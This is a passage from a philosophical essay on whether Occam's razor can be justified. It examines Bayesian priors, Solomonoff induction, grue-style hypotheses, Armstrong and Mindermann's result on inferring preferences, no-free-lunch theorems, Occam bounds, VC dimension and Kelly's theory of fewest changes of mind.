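A thousand bits is only 125 characters of ordinary text, but we can put the peak at any length. Someone who read a thousand characters a minute, day and night for eighty years, would read about 340 billion bits. If we put the peak at a trillion bits, the forced preference for brevity would begin only among hypotheses too long for anyone to read. We can also rank any finite set of hypotheses in any order, regardless of length, and assign probabilities to match.

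The argument also doesn't depend on what "length" measures. However the hypotheses are ordered, even with grue-like ones near the front, their probabilities must still fall towards zero along the list. The argument shows only that the probabilities of an infinite list of hypotheses have a finite sum. It would equally support a preference for hypotheses that come early in an arbitrary ordering.

It also concerns single hypotheses, whereas a preference for simplicity usually includes expecting the truth to be simple. Under the prior that peaks at 1,000 bits, each long hypothesis is extremely improbable, just as each ticket in a large lottery is unlikely to win. But the same prior makes it nearly certain that the true hypothesis is hundreds of bits long, because so many hypotheses are that long.

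A brain or a computer with finite memory can also state only finitely many hypotheses. It may represent the others indirectly, through a general rule for assigning probabilities, but that rule then determines how it ranks the hypotheses it will ever compare, and the counting argument doesn't limit that ranking. The argument therefore doesn't refute Yudkowsky's claim for any mind whose preferences anyone could observe.

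### The penalty on flexible hypotheses

The Bayesian penalty on flexible hypotheses is more useful, because it applies to ordinary data and over ranges that matter. Suppose someone tosses a coin ten times and gets six heads. One hypothesis is that the coin is fair. The other is that it has some fixed bias, with every value from 0 (always tails) to 1 (always heads) equally likely.

If the coin is fair, any particular sequence of ten results has a probability of (1/2)^10, or 0.00098. If the bias is unknown, every number of heads from 0 to 10 is equally probable, so six heads has a probability of 1/11. There are 210 equally probable sequences with six heads, so each has a probability of 1/2,310, or 0.00043. The sequence that occurred is about 2.3 times as probable on the fair-coin hypothesis. Someone who began by thinking the two hypotheses equally probable should now be about 69 per cent confident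 that the coin is fair.

Yet the second hypothesis includes a bias of 0.6, which fits the sequence better than 0.5 does, giving it a probability of 0.6^6 × 0.4^4, or 0.0012. If we judged hypotheses by their best fit, the unknown bias would always do at least as well as the fair coin, because 0.5 is one of the biases it includes. It does worse here because the probabilities each hypothesis assigns to the 1,024 possible sequences must add up to 1. The fair-coin hypothesis assigns them all the same probability, while the unknown-bias hypothesis assigns a large share to lopsided sequences, including 1/11 to ten heads in a row, which leaves less for sequences like the one that occurred.

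If nine of the ten tosses are heads, the sequence still has a probability of 0.00098 if the coin is fair, but 1/110, or 0.0091, if the bias is unknown, so the data favour the flexible hypothesis by about 9 to 1. The penalty on flexibility can therefore be outweighed when the flexible hypothesis fits the data much better. Given the starting odds and the spread of probability over biases, this result follows from the laws of probability, without an added rule in favour of simple hypotheses. A machine that started from the same assumptions and obeyed those laws would get the same result.

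The odds and the spread, however, are assumptions, so part of the preference for the simple hypothesis comes from the prior. Someone who began by thinking an unknown bias three times as probable as a fair coin would still favour it after six heads, by about 4 to 3. Even equal odds are not fully neutral, because they place half of the probability on a bias of exactly 0.5, which is one point among infinitely many. A person who spread their belief evenly over all the biases would give exact fairness a probability of zero, and no series of tosses could raise it.

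How widely a hypothesis spreads its probability matters just as much. Suppose that under the rival hypothesis the bias lies between 0.5 and 0.7, with every value in that range equally probable. This hypothesis still has an adjustable number, but the sequence with six heads now has an average probability of about 0.0011, so it narrowly beats the fair coin. *The Relativity of Induction* (Muhlstein, 2020) makes the general point that a model's confidence in some possibilities can rise only if its confidence in others falls. Here, the narrower range fits a sequence with six heads well because it leaves little probability for sequences with only one.

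The penalty falls on flexibility, which is only one of the things people mean by complexity. Suppose a hypothesis lists the results of ten coin tosses, and the list happens to be right. It is longer to state than "the coin is fair", but it has no flexibility. It gives the observed sequence a probability of 1, so its likelihood is 1,024 times that of the fair-coin hypothesis. Its low prior probability keeps us from believing it. There are 1,024 such lists, and if we divide our belief evenly among them, the lists together predict no better than the fair coin.

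For the same reason, the penalty does not favour "all emeralds are green" over "all emeralds are grue". Neither hypothesis has adjustable numbers, and both imply that every emerald examined before 2100 will be green. Someone who thinks that emeralds examined after some unknown date will be blue is penalised, because each green emerald rules out the dates that have already passed. The jeweller is not penalised, because she fixed her date in advance. The person who continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 42 also escapes the penalty. Even if we leave the constant 4/3 in that formula open, every value of it gives the same first four numbers, so the flexible version assigns no probability to any others.

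### Solomonoff's prior

A prior has to take account of how hypotheses are stated to rank green above grue. In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to do this for every computable hypothesis. His method uses universal computers, which can run any program written for any other machine.

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that makes a given universal computer produce it. Avni (2024), in *Indistinguishability as a constraint on priors*, compares two endless sequences, one of all zeros and one of twenty zeros followed by only ones. In a language resembling common programming languages, a program for the first takes 19 characters, since it only has to repeat "output 0" forever. A program for the second takes 55, since it has to count to twenty and then switch. If 0 stands for a green emerald and 1 for a blue one, the second sequence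 is a case of grue.

Solomonoff turned such lengths into probabilities by imagining a universal computer that runs a random program, with each bit of the program chosen by a coin toss. A particular program of ten bits comes up with probability 1/1,024, and in general a program of *l* bits comes up with probability 2^−*l*. The prior probability of a sequence x is the probability that the machine's output begins with x:

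M(x) = the sum of 2^−*l*(p) over all programs p whose output begins with x

Here *l*(p) is the length of p, and we count each program only up to the bit at which it has produced x, so as not to count its continuations again. To predict the next digit, we divide the probability of the longer sequence by that of x, so the probability that a 1 comes next is M(x1)/M(x). Sequences with short programs dominate the sum, but the others stay in it. For this reason *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short guide to the field, credits the method to Epicurus as well as to Occam, because Epicurus advised keeping every explanation that fits the data.

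The result depends on which universal computer we use, and the standard answer to this worry is the invariance theorem. For any two universal computers, an object's complexity on one differs from its complexity on the other by at most a constant, which depends on the computers but not on the object. The proof uses an interpreter, a program that translates the second computer's instructions for the first. If we put the interpreter in front of any program for the second computer, the first will produce the same output. An object's complexity on the first computer is therefore at most its complexity on the second plus the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction.

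This is reassuring for very long sequences. If an object has a complexity of a billion bits, an interpreter of ten thousand bits makes little difference. But the theorem doesn't limit the size of the constant, which can exceed any difference we care about. Avni imagines a language with a command "twentyzeros()" that outputs twenty zeros followed by endless ones. The grue-like sequence then takes 13 characters, and the row of zeros still takes 19. If each character is eight bits and we count only the shortest program for each sequence, the row of zeros is about 5 × 10^86 times as probable as the grue-like sequence in the ordinary language, but the grue-like sequence is about 280 trillion times as probable as the row of zeros in Avni's. Both languages can express every computable hypothesis, and the invariance theorem holds between them.

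Muhlstein generalises the trick. Given any finite set of hypotheses, we can design a universal language that assigns them short and long descriptions in whatever order we want. We can do the same after seeing the data, with the hypotheses that still fit. So no finite amount of data guarantees that one surviving hypothesis will be more probable than another in every universal language. Evidence eventually overcomes a bad choice of language only where the hypotheses make different predictions about that evidence, and green and grue make the same predictions about every emerald until 2100.

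To rule out a language with a contrived command like "twentyzeros()" by insisting on the simplest universal computer, we need a way to measure the simplicity of computers. If we measure how long it takes to describe each machine in the language of some reference machine, the reference machine comes out simplest, because it needs no interpreter to run its own programs. Any machine would come out simplest if we chose it as the reference, just as "green" and "grue" each seem basic to the people who grew up with them. Some other test might pick out a single machine, for instance by counting the physical parts each one needs. But such a test would depend on facts about the physical world, and so would no longer be part of the theory of probability or computation.

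Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, quotes Solomonoff's admission that he had for quite some time thought the dependence on a machine "a serious flaw". In later writings, Solomonoff came to treat the choice of machine as an unavoidably subjective way of including what one already believes.

No actual reasoner can do more than approximate Solomonoff's prior, whichever machine defines it. A reasoner using the exact prior would learn to predict every sequence that a program can generate, and no computable method can do that. Given any computable predictor, we could write a program that works out the predictor's next forecast and outputs whichever digit was given the lower probability. The predictor would never get better at predicting that program's output. According to *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022), different computable approximations do not always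 converge on the same predictions. Defenders of the prior who accept approximations can therefore no longer say that differences between starting points disappear in the end, while those who insist on the exact prior are defending a method that no one can follow.

### Whether Solomonoff's prior justifies Occam's razor

Supporters of the method have often drawn a stronger conclusion from it, that mathematics justifies Occam's razor. Solomonoff's predictors favour sequences with short programs, and he proved in 1978 that their predictions converge on the true probabilities whenever the source of the data is computable, in a slightly extended sense. Favouring simplicity therefore seems to lead to the truth in nearly every case.

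Sterkenburg rejects this inference on the basis of a theorem that Wood, Sunehag and Hutter published in 2013. The theorem concerns another way to build a predictor, without programs fed by coin tosses. Such a predictor gives every computable hypothesis some weight above zero, by any rule that a computer can at least approximate. It averages the hypotheses' predictions, and after each observation it shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted it best. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter proved that these predictors are exactly Solomonoff's, so every universal computer corresponds to a choice of weights and vice versa.

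We can now restate the argument's first premise, that these predictors favour simplicity, as the claim that they assume the source of the data is computable. The second premise becomes the claim that they are reliable if the source is computable. It follows only that predictors which make a certain assumption do well when the assumption is true, and this holds for any countable set of hypotheses. A predictor that gave weight only to grue-like hypotheses, one for each possible date, would have the same guarantee if one of them were true.

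The theorem also shows that the simplicity bias is weak. Over any finite set of hypotheses, the weights can favor complex ones as strongly as we like, and the result is still a Solomonoff predictor for some universal computer. The weights do affect the speed of learning. The total expected error, by the usual logarithmic measure, is at most −log₂ of the true source's initial weight, or about 10 if that weight was 1 in 1,000. A predictor that favors short hypotheses will therefore learn a short truth quickly, just as one that favors long hypotheses will learn a long truth quickly. We would have to know something about the truth to say that favoring short hypotheses is better.

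The assumption of computability could itself be seen as a preference for simplicity, since a world that no program could describe would be complicated in a clear sense. Sterkenburg grants that any assumption demands simplicity in the weak sense that it restricts the possibilities. But he replies that showing computability to be a privileged kind of simplicity would take a new argument, and that even then simplicity as such would not make the predictor reliable. In his 2026 chapter he adds that many other random processes could replace the fair coin that writes the programs and produce the same class of predictors. The link between short programs and high probability then disappears, but the predictors remain reliable, because their reliability depends only on every computable hypothesis having some weight.

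This seems right, and it refutes the claim that mathematics has vindicated Occam's razor. Solomonoff's prior can still serve, more modestly, as a model of a reasoner who has already chosen a language and prefers hypotheses with short descriptions in it.

### Trying to fix the language

The objection from "twentyzeros()" would no longer apply if there were one right language for measuring length. The best-known proposal is to choose the language by what the world is fundamentally like. The American philosopher David Lewis used this approach in 1983 in his theory of laws of nature, which he took to be the theorems of whichever true system best combines simplicity with information. Any system can be made very simple by inventing a predicate F that applies to all and only the things in worlds where the system holds. "Everything is F" then states the whole system. To prevent this, Lewis measured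 simplicity only in a language whose basic predicates stand for perfectly natural properties, the fundamental ones on which everything else depends. Mass is a plausible example of such a property, unlike being a table.

Bradley applies the same remedy to priors. We first restate each hypothesis using only predicates for natural properties, then give shorter statements more probability. If we assume for convenience that green and blue are natural, "grue if examined before 2100 and otherwise bleen" reduces to "green", while "grue" needs two colours and a date. In the world with two emeralds, this method yields the prior that favours emeralds of the same colour. Colours are probably not fundamental, and defining "green" in terms of physics would take a long statement. But "grue" would need that statement, a similar one for blue, and the date.

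Bradley holds that rational belief should follow the fundamental structure of the world, and he regards this as a basic fact about rationality that nothing further explains. One of his supporting examples is jade, which is really two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that look and feel alike but have little in common chemically. Philosophers who argue about whether there can be laws about jade do not appeal to its uniform appearance, even when that would help their case. He infers that we generalise over fundamental properties and not over the ones that our senses happen to group together. But those philosophers already know that jade is two minerals. Before anyone had analysed jade, it was reasonable to generalise from one piece to the next, and a prior is supposed to represent what we should believe before the analysis.

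The method also requires us to recognise the natural properties before we have any evidence. Bradley argues that we can. Given a description of a Newtonian world, he says, we could tell that mass is fundamental in it and momentum is not, without knowing whether the world is real. He leaves to other work the question of how we could tell, and he restricts the method to comparisons between worlds with the same fundamental properties. The method therefore gives no prior odds between Newtonian and quantum physics, the sort of choice in which scientists most often appeal to simplicity.

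Avni objects that the method assumes a good measure of the length of statements, which is what is in dispute. Restricting the predicates to green and blue doesn't help if the rest of the language can still contain a shortcut for "twenty of the first and then the second". He argues that if we had such a measure, we wouldn't need natural properties, because we could number a reasoner's experiences instead. The first gets 0, and each later one gets the number of an earlier experience if the reasoner can't distinguish the two, or else the next unused number. Twenty-three views of a green emerald give twenty-three 0s, while twenty views of green followed by three of blue give twenty 0s and then three 1s. The reasoner then gives more probability to simpler patterns of numbers, without using words such as "green" and "grue".

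Avni applies the method to imaginary Martians who see no colours but hear a beep whenever they meet something grue. After twenty beeps, a Martian should expect more beeps, and therefore more grue things. Avni thinks this is correct, and it is hard to see what else the Martian could reasonably expect. Yet a Martian and a human who have met the same twenty emeralds now expect different things of the next one, and neither has made a mistake. On this view, reasoners who share a norm can still reach different conclusions if their senses divide the world differently.

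Bradley rejects an older view of this type, which he finds in the work of Rudolf Carnap, because it makes priors depend on our bodies. He sees no reason why someone whose eyes improved enough to see infrared should change their priors about the world. Avni answers that they would not, because they would treat the new kind of experience as further evidence and update on it. A more serious difficulty is that hardly anyone has ever had two indistinguishable experiences. If each new kind of experience gets the next number, the pattern of a real life is 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. Its simplest continuation is that every experience will be new, which gives no reason to expect another sunrise. Avni sets this problem aside because his method describes an ideal reasoner, but if the ideal gives actual people no reason to expect another sunrise, it does not explain what is wrong with expecting blue emeralds.

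Pruss (2026), in *Algorithmic priors and human nature*, proposes to use ordinary human language. He objects to starting with the language of natural properties because science exists partly to discover which properties are natural, and we cannot be obliged to know this before we begin. Scientific revolutions illustrate the problem, since they often consist in inventing a language in which the world is easier to describe. The choice of language still needs some restriction. Pruss imagines a language in which only fairies have short descriptions. Anyone who based their priors on it would begin almost certain that the world was full of fairies. He concludes that we should use a language that suits our nature as communicators, and accepts that this makes the theory of knowledge centred on human beings.

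But why would hypotheses that are short in a human language tend to be true? Pruss suggests that human nature may require us to trust human nature, and that this trust is justified if a God who loves truth created us. Readers who don't share his theology have only the first suggestion, which explains why people would rely on such a prior but not why it would favor true hypotheses. His proposal gives humans a reason to use a human language, but it gives no such reason to a Martian or to a machine with other ways of communicating.

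### What a shared prior would not settle

In *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that even a reasoner that measured simplicity in the same language as people might draw different conclusions about what other people want, a subject on which people are very confident.

Suppose we watch a man play chess. He makes some good moves, but he loses his queen and then the game. We conclude that he wanted to win and played badly. Armstrong and Mindermann divide such an explanation into a reward, which represents what the man wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all his habits and errors. Many pairs of reward and planner yield the same moves. He may want to make exactly the moves he makes, and have a perfect planner. He may want nothing, and have a planner that produces those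 moves regardless. Or he may want to lose, and have a planner that works against his wants in exactly the way that produces the same good and bad moves. We couldn't tell which explanation is right by watching more games, because each can account for whatever he does.

A preference for short explanations does not favour ours either. Any pair of planner and reward that reproduces the man's behaviour contains enough information to work that behaviour out, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. The explanation that he wants each move he makes consists of that description and a fixed instruction of a few words, and so does the explanation that he wants nothing. Both are therefore within a small constant of the shortest possible length. Ours has to separate what he wanted from where he went wrong, which can't be worked out from the behaviour alone, and Armstrong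 and Mindermann argue that this extra information probably makes it longer. We can get the explanation that he wants to lose from ours by reversing the reward and then reversing the planner's response to it, so it is at most two minus signs longer.

The result holds only up to a constant, so a critic could choose a language in which ordinary human psychology has a very short description, making our explanation of the chess player the shortest. But the critic would need to know human psychology to choose that language, and would be building the assumption into it. People make such assumptions about one another without noticing, such as that someone playing chess normally wants to win. A reasoner without them could share our prior in every other respect, watch the man play a thousand games, and still have no reason to think he minded losing his queen.

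## What theorems about learning guarantee

A jeweller who expects blue emeralds can obey logic and the laws of probability and still predict badly. If every learner that predicts well has to favour simple hypotheses, a preference for simplicity is still instrumentally necessary. Several theorems about learning seem to show that good predictors must have this preference, and some of the people who proved them have said so.

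### No free lunch

Suppose three switches control a lamp. Each switch can be up or down, so there are eight settings, and at each setting the lamp is either on or off. Someone tries five settings and finds the lamp on whenever the first switch is up and off whenever it is down. Of the three settings left, two have the first switch up and one has it down. The obvious guess is that only the first switch matters, so the lamp will be on at those two settings and off at the other.

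The lamp could behave in eight ways at the three untried settings, and all eight agree with the five observations. For each of the eight, the table shows how many of the three predictions would be right using the obvious guess, its opposite, and always predicting "on".

| What the lamp really does | Obvious guess (on, on, off) | Opposite (off, off, on) | Always on |
|---|---|---|---|
| on, on, on | 2 | 1 | 3 |
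| on, on, off | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| on, off, on | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| on, off, off | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| off, on, on | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| off, on, off | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| off, off, on | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| off, off, off | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| *Average* | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Any other set of predictions would also average 1.5, because the lamp is on in four of the eight cases at each untried setting and off in the other four. This is a small instance of the no-free-lunch theorem, which goes back to work by David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer in the early 1990s. *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* (Keinath-Esmail and Louis, 2025) states that no learning algorithm does better than random guessing when we average uniformly over every function it might have to learn. This includes algorithms that prefer simple functions.

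Averaging uniformly over the eight cases treats the untried settings as three coin tosses, which nobody can learn to predict. The even prior over two emeralds makes the same assumption. The theorem gives no reason to think that real lamps are like this, so it doesn't show that learning is hopeless. It does show that a learner can beat guessing in some cases only by doing worse than guessing in others. To predict well, a learner therefore needs a bias that suits the lamp. The theorem doesn't favour any particular bias, so it can't show that the bias must be towards simplicity.

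According to other versions of the theorem, which don't use an average, every learning algorithm will probably do badly in some situations where another algorithm would do well. Some have concluded that no algorithm can have a theoretical justification. Tom Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald argued in 2021 that this goes too far, and Sterkenburg builds on their argument in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (2024). He points out that many learning methods need both data and a set of hypotheses to choose from, which he calls the model. One such method picks whichever hypothesis in the model makes the fewest mistakes on the data. Once the model is fixed, the no-free-lunch theorem applies, and the method will fail in some situations. But we can still prove that for any model of a suitable kind, the method will probably find a hypothesis nearly as good as the best one in that model.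 This guarantee is relative to the model, so if the model contains only hypotheses in which one switch works the lamp, and the lamp in fact responds to all three, even the best hypothesis available may be poor.

### The Occam bound

The simplest guarantee of this type concerns a model with a finite number of hypotheses, written |H|. Suppose each hypothesis is a rule for sorting photographs from an underwater camera into those that show a sea bass and those that don't. The learner sees m photographs with the right answers attached and picks a rule that sorts all of them correctly. If the old and new photographs come independently from the same source, then with probability at least 1 − δ the chosen rule's rate of error on new photographs satisfies

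error ≤ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / m

The chapter *Occam's Razor* in Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani's textbook *An Introduction to Computational Learning Theory* (1994) gives a version of this short proof. A rule is bad if its error rate is above ε. A bad rule sorts one random photograph correctly with probability below 1 − ε, and all m correctly with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that at least one of them sorts all m correctly is at most |H|e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound.

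With a thousand photographs and δ = 0.05, a model of 2^20 rules, about a million, gives a maximum error of about 0.017. A model of 2^200 rules gives about 0.14, and one of 2^1000 gives about 0.70, which is worse than a coin toss. Simplicity matters because there are fewer short rules than long ones. There are 2^20 strings of twenty binary digits and 2^200 strings of two hundred, so a learner that fits all its data with a rule from the twenty-digit set has a much better guarantee than one that had to search the two-hundred-digit set. Kearns and Vazirani call a result of this kind "a formal justification of the Occam principle", though in a restricted setting.

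But the proof uses only the number of rules, not their length. Any million rules would have the same guarantee, however long, provided the learner chose them before seeing the photographs. Judea Pearl, who studied the connection between simplicity and credibility in 1978, recognized this. Sterkenburg quotes him as saying that the role of simplicity was "only incidental to the analysis".

Shalizi, in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010), shows this with a deliberately absurd model. He lists all possible rules in order and considers only those whose place in the list is p^(p^p), where p is a prime number no greater than the number of data points. With a thousand data points, there are 168 such rules. If one of them fits all the data, the bound on its error is about 0.008, half the figure for the million twenty-digit rules. If the list runs through binary strings from the shortest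 upwards, the rule for p = 7 is more than two million digits long. These rules do have short descriptions, such as "number 7^(7^7) in the list", but the bound doesn't depend on that. If we chose 168 strings of two million digits by tossing coins, almost none would have a short description, and the bound would be the same. As Shalizi says, the bound is low because the search is restricted, and short rules are useful only because there are few of them.

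He also objects that Occam's razor is supposed to lead to the truth, whereas the bound concerns prediction. A model we know to be false sometimes predicts better than the true one, because the true one has more unknown quantities than we can estimate from the data.

The bound does not help against grue either. A jeweller who considers only "all emeralds are grue" and "all emeralds are bleen" has as many hypotheses as a colleague who considers only "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are blue", so after examining the same emeralds they have the same guarantee. The guarantee covers only new cases from the same source as the old ones, and none of the examples so far come from emeralds that people will first examine after 2100. The mathematics assumes, but does not prove, that old and new cases share a source, and this assumption partly serves the same purpose as Hume's uniformity principle.

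### Occam and anti-Occam algorithms

In practice, a learner does not know in advance how long a rule it will need. Anselm Blumer and colleagues addressed this in 1987 by defining an Occam algorithm, which must run reasonably fast and find a rule that fits all the data. The rule need not be the shortest, but its permitted length must grow more slowly than the number of examples. Suppose the true rule has 20 digits and the permitted length is 20 times the square root of the number of examples. With 10,000 examples, the learner may use up to 2,000 digits, and the bound on its error is about 0.14. With a million examples, it may use up to 20,000 digits, and the bound falls to about 0.014. Blumer and colleagues proved that if a family of rules has an Occam algorithm, a learner can reach any desired accuracy with a manageable number of examples.

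In *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2020), the philosopher Daniel Herrmann answered with a theorem he calls very similar, which on the same interpretation would justify an "Anti-Occam's Razor" that favours complex hypotheses. According to Keinath-Esmail and Louis, his algorithm considers the same number of rules as an Occam algorithm but takes the most complex ones. The proof depends only on that number, so the anti-Occam learner needs no more examples than an Occam learner. Herrmann had to assume that some rule in the restricted set fits the data. He thought Occam algorithms depended on a similar assumption, because a learner cannot know that the truth is among the rules it considers.

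Keinath-Esmail and Louis reject the comparison for two reasons. A rule usually has infinitely many representations, since we can always pad it, so there may be no "most complex" ones to start from. And the definition of an Occam algorithm does ensure that the true rule is in range, because it always permits rules at least as long as the true one. If that length is unknown, a learner can start with the shortest rules and raise the limit until it includes the true one. A learner that searches some other small set could learn just as quickly, but only if it had information about where to look, such as a particular connection between the true rule's number and certain primes.

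This advantage is real, but it isn't specific to simplicity. Keinath-Esmail and Louis themselves say that any other discrete quantity with an obvious lowest value would in principle provide it, and that length is merely a convenient one. Shalizi, in a comment on the dispute, thinks they are unfair to call the anti-Occam algorithms ill-defined. He says the algorithms seem well-defined but dependent on how we represent the rules, as the original Occam algorithms are too. He seems to be right, at least where there are finitely many rules, each with a single code. We can then reverse the order of the codes, so that the rule that had the shortest code gets the longest, and so on. The anti-Occam algorithm for the old code is the Occam algorithm for the new one. With infinitely many codes we cannot do this, because there is no longest code. As in the counting argument about priors, having a shortest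 code but no longest one does not show which hypotheses should come first.

Keinath-Esmail and Louis agree with Herrmann that Occam algorithms give no reason to think simple hypotheses more credible. They defend only the algorithms' practical value when one knows little about the problem. Raymond Board and Leonard Pitt proved a partial converse in 1990. For many families of rules, if any reasonably fast learner exists, then so does an Occam algorithm. This doesn't prove that simplicity is necessary, because it shows only that a learner could use an Occam algorithm for these families, not that other learners would do worse.

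A learner can sometimes find a rule faster by searching a larger set of hypotheses. Suppose the true rule for a lamp with many switches is "on if A and B are up, or C and D are up, or E and F are up". Nobody knows a fast method for finding a rule of this form that fits a given set of examples, and the problem is as hard as some notoriously hard ones. But we can rewrite any such rule as a string of three-way alternatives joined by "and", beginning "A or C or E is up, and A or C or F is up". This second form covers every rule of the first and many more, and there is a fast method for finding one that fits. So a learner with limited time should search the larger set, even though it will need more examples.

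### What Sterkenburg claims to justify

Most useful models contain infinitely many hypotheses, so we cannot put their number into the bound. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published a substitute in 1971, now called the VC dimension. It is the largest number of points that a model can label in every possible way, if we may choose where the points go. Suppose we reduce each of the camera's photographs to two numbers, the size of the main object and the brightness, so that every photograph becomes a point in a square. The model consists of all straight lines, each with "sea bass" on one side and "other" on the other. Three points that are not in a row can be labelled in eight ways, and for each of these some line separates the labels correctly. This is not possible with four points. For example, if they are the corners of a square, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from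 the other pair. The VC dimension of straight lines in a plane is therefore three, while that of the curves y = sin(ax) is infinite.

Their central result, in the form Sterkenburg uses, is that a finite VC dimension is necessary and sufficient for a guarantee about how many examples a learner needs. Under this guarantee, for any margin of error and any level of confidence short of certainty, some number of examples is enough for the learner to come within that margin of the best hypothesis in the model, with that confidence. The same number is enough whatever the source of the data, and it grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension, so a less flexible model needs fewer examples.

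This is a genuine case of instrumental necessity, since no learner can have that guarantee with a model of infinite VC dimension. Sterkenburg's argument from it runs as follows:

1. We face a problem of classification and already know, or are willing to assume, something about it.
2. We want a method that is good relative to what we assume, and we take the guarantee as our standard of a good method.
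3. Only a model with a finite VC dimension allows the guarantee, and a lower dimension makes it stronger.
4. So we have a reason to express our assumptions, as far as we can, in a model with a low VC dimension.

He calls this a means-ends argument for simplicity, and the words "as far as we can" are essential to it. The simplest model contains a single hypothesis, so a learner using it is certain to find the best hypothesis in the model but learns nothing. The learner's total error is the error of the best hypothesis in the model plus whatever the learner adds by failing to find it. The theorem concerns only the second part. Simplifying the model reduces that part but usually increases the first, and we need knowledge of the subject to tell by how much.

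Sterkenburg claims less than the phrase "Occam's razor" suggests. Simplicity in his sense is a property of models rather than of individual hypotheses, so a model containing only three polynomials of the ninetieth degree is simple. He doesn't claim that the simpler of two hypotheses is more likely to be true or will predict better, and he offers no reason to choose one simple model over another. His norm governs what we should assume before we look at the data, and we could follow it even if we preferred long formulas to short ones.

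It also has little to do with current practice, as he admits, because engineers now tend to use very flexible models. In a sequel, also called *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* and circulated as a draft in October 2025, he extends the argument to regularisation, which means accepting a worse fit to the data to get a simpler hypothesis. The learner arranges a large model into a series of nested smaller ones, such as polynomials of degree at most one, at most two, and so on. It then chooses the hypothesis with the lowest sum of its error rate on the data and a penalty that rises with the VC dimension of the first model in the series that contains that hypothesis.

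The argument looks circular because the learner chooses the series of models, and the penalty helps if the best hypothesis is in an early model but hurts if it is in a late one. Sterkenburg replies that the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss. He considers a series of a hundred models with VC dimensions from 1 to 100, and compares regularisation with choosing the best fit from the largest model. With δ = 0.05, the guaranteed margin of error without regularisation is proportional to the square root of 100 + 3. With regularisation it is proportional to the square root of n + 4.6 + 3, where n is the dimension of the model that contains the best hypothesis, and 4.6 (the natural logarithm of 100) is added because the guarantee must cover a hundred models at once. If n is 25, regularisation makes the margin 44 per cent smaller. If n is 100, the worst case, it makes the margin about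 2 per cent larger. Regularisation gives the better guarantee whenever the best hypothesis is in one of the first 95 models.

This may be little comfort to an unlucky learner, who chose regularisation because the original guarantee was too weak to be useful. Sterkenburg answers that such a learner will probably discover that the series of models was badly chosen. For an early model, the error rate on the data is a reliable guide to the error rate on new cases, so a bad hypothesis will have a high error rate on the data. If the learner selects a hypothesis from a late model despite the heavy penalty, that is also a sign of a badly chosen series. In either case, the learner knows to start again with different assumptions.

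Sterkenburg's argument does seem to justify regularisation without assuming that the world is simple, as he intended. It also applies to any series whose early models are inflexible. If one jeweller put a small model of grue-like hypotheses first, and a colleague did the same with green-like ones, both would have the same guarantees and the same reason to regularise. The guarantees are also not necessary for predicting well. Sterkenburg acknowledges that very flexible models have recently learned well without regularisation, and leaves the consequences to later work. Neural networks are the main example. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that their success depends on some bias that suits their data, but that bias need not come from an explicit penalty, and researchers have had to measure it.

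### The fewest changes of mind

The American philosopher Kevin Kelly has defended simplicity by considering how a learner gets to the truth rather than how often it errs. A bell in a distant tower illustrates his theorem. It will ring some finite number of times, possibly zero, and then never again. A listener wants to know how many times it will ring, but can't predict how long each silence will last. The simplest answer compatible with the evidence is always the number of rings so far.

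A listener who always gives that answer will end up with the truth, and will change their answer n times if the bell rings n times. No method that is sure to settle eventually on the right number, whatever it is, can guarantee fewer changes. If the silence goes on long enough, such a method must arrive at the answer zero, or it would never be right about a bell that never rings. The bell may then ring once and stay silent until the method arrives at one, then ring again, and so on. So for every n, some timing of n rings forces the method to change its answer at least n times.

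Suppose a listener announces, before hearing anything, that the bell will ring three times. If the silence continues, they must eventually change their answer to zero. If the bell then rings n times, with long pauses between rings, they may have to change it n more times, so the worst case is n + 1 changes, whatever n is. The same reasoning applies to anyone who names too large a number later on. A listener may decline to answer indefinitely, because Kelly counts only the withdrawal of an answer already given. But a listener who does answer, and wants the fewest changes in the worst case, must not name a number larger than the number of rings they have heard. Simplicity thus keeps us on what Kelly, quoted by Sterkenburg, calls "the straightest possible path to the truth".

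Unlike the Occam bound, this result singles out the simplest hypothesis and shows that favouring that hypothesis is necessary for a stated goal. But it gives the listener no reason to believe the bell has finished. After two rings, "two" may be very improbable, and a listener following the theorem would still choose it over "three". The theorem also doesn't limit how long the listener may be wrong, and it compares only worst cases. If the bell does ring three times, the person who said "three" at the outset may never have to change their mind, while the cautious listener changes three times.

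What counts as simple here depends on the range of possibilities. Suppose emeralds may all be green, or may be green until some unknown date and blue from then on. Someone who predicts green until a blue stone turns up will change their mind at most once. Someone who predicts grue (green until 2100 and blue afterwards) may have to change when the stones stay green after 2100, and again if they turn blue later. Kelly's standard therefore favours green. Now suppose the jeweller thinks emeralds may all be grue, or may be grue until some unknown date and bleen (blue until 2100 and green afterwards) from then on. Then predicting grue takes at most one change, and predicting green may take two, the first when the stones turn blue in 2100 and the second if they later turn green again. Describing the same possibilities in different words does not affect the result, which is an improvement on measures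 of description length. The result does depend on which possibilities the reasoner takes seriously, and the theorem takes those as given.

### Norton's alternative

John Norton holds that only local facts justify an induction, and he thinks it is a mistake to look for a general defence of simplicity. In *The Material Theory of Induction* (2021), he argues that when scientists rightly appeal to simplicity, "simplicity" is shorthand for background facts.

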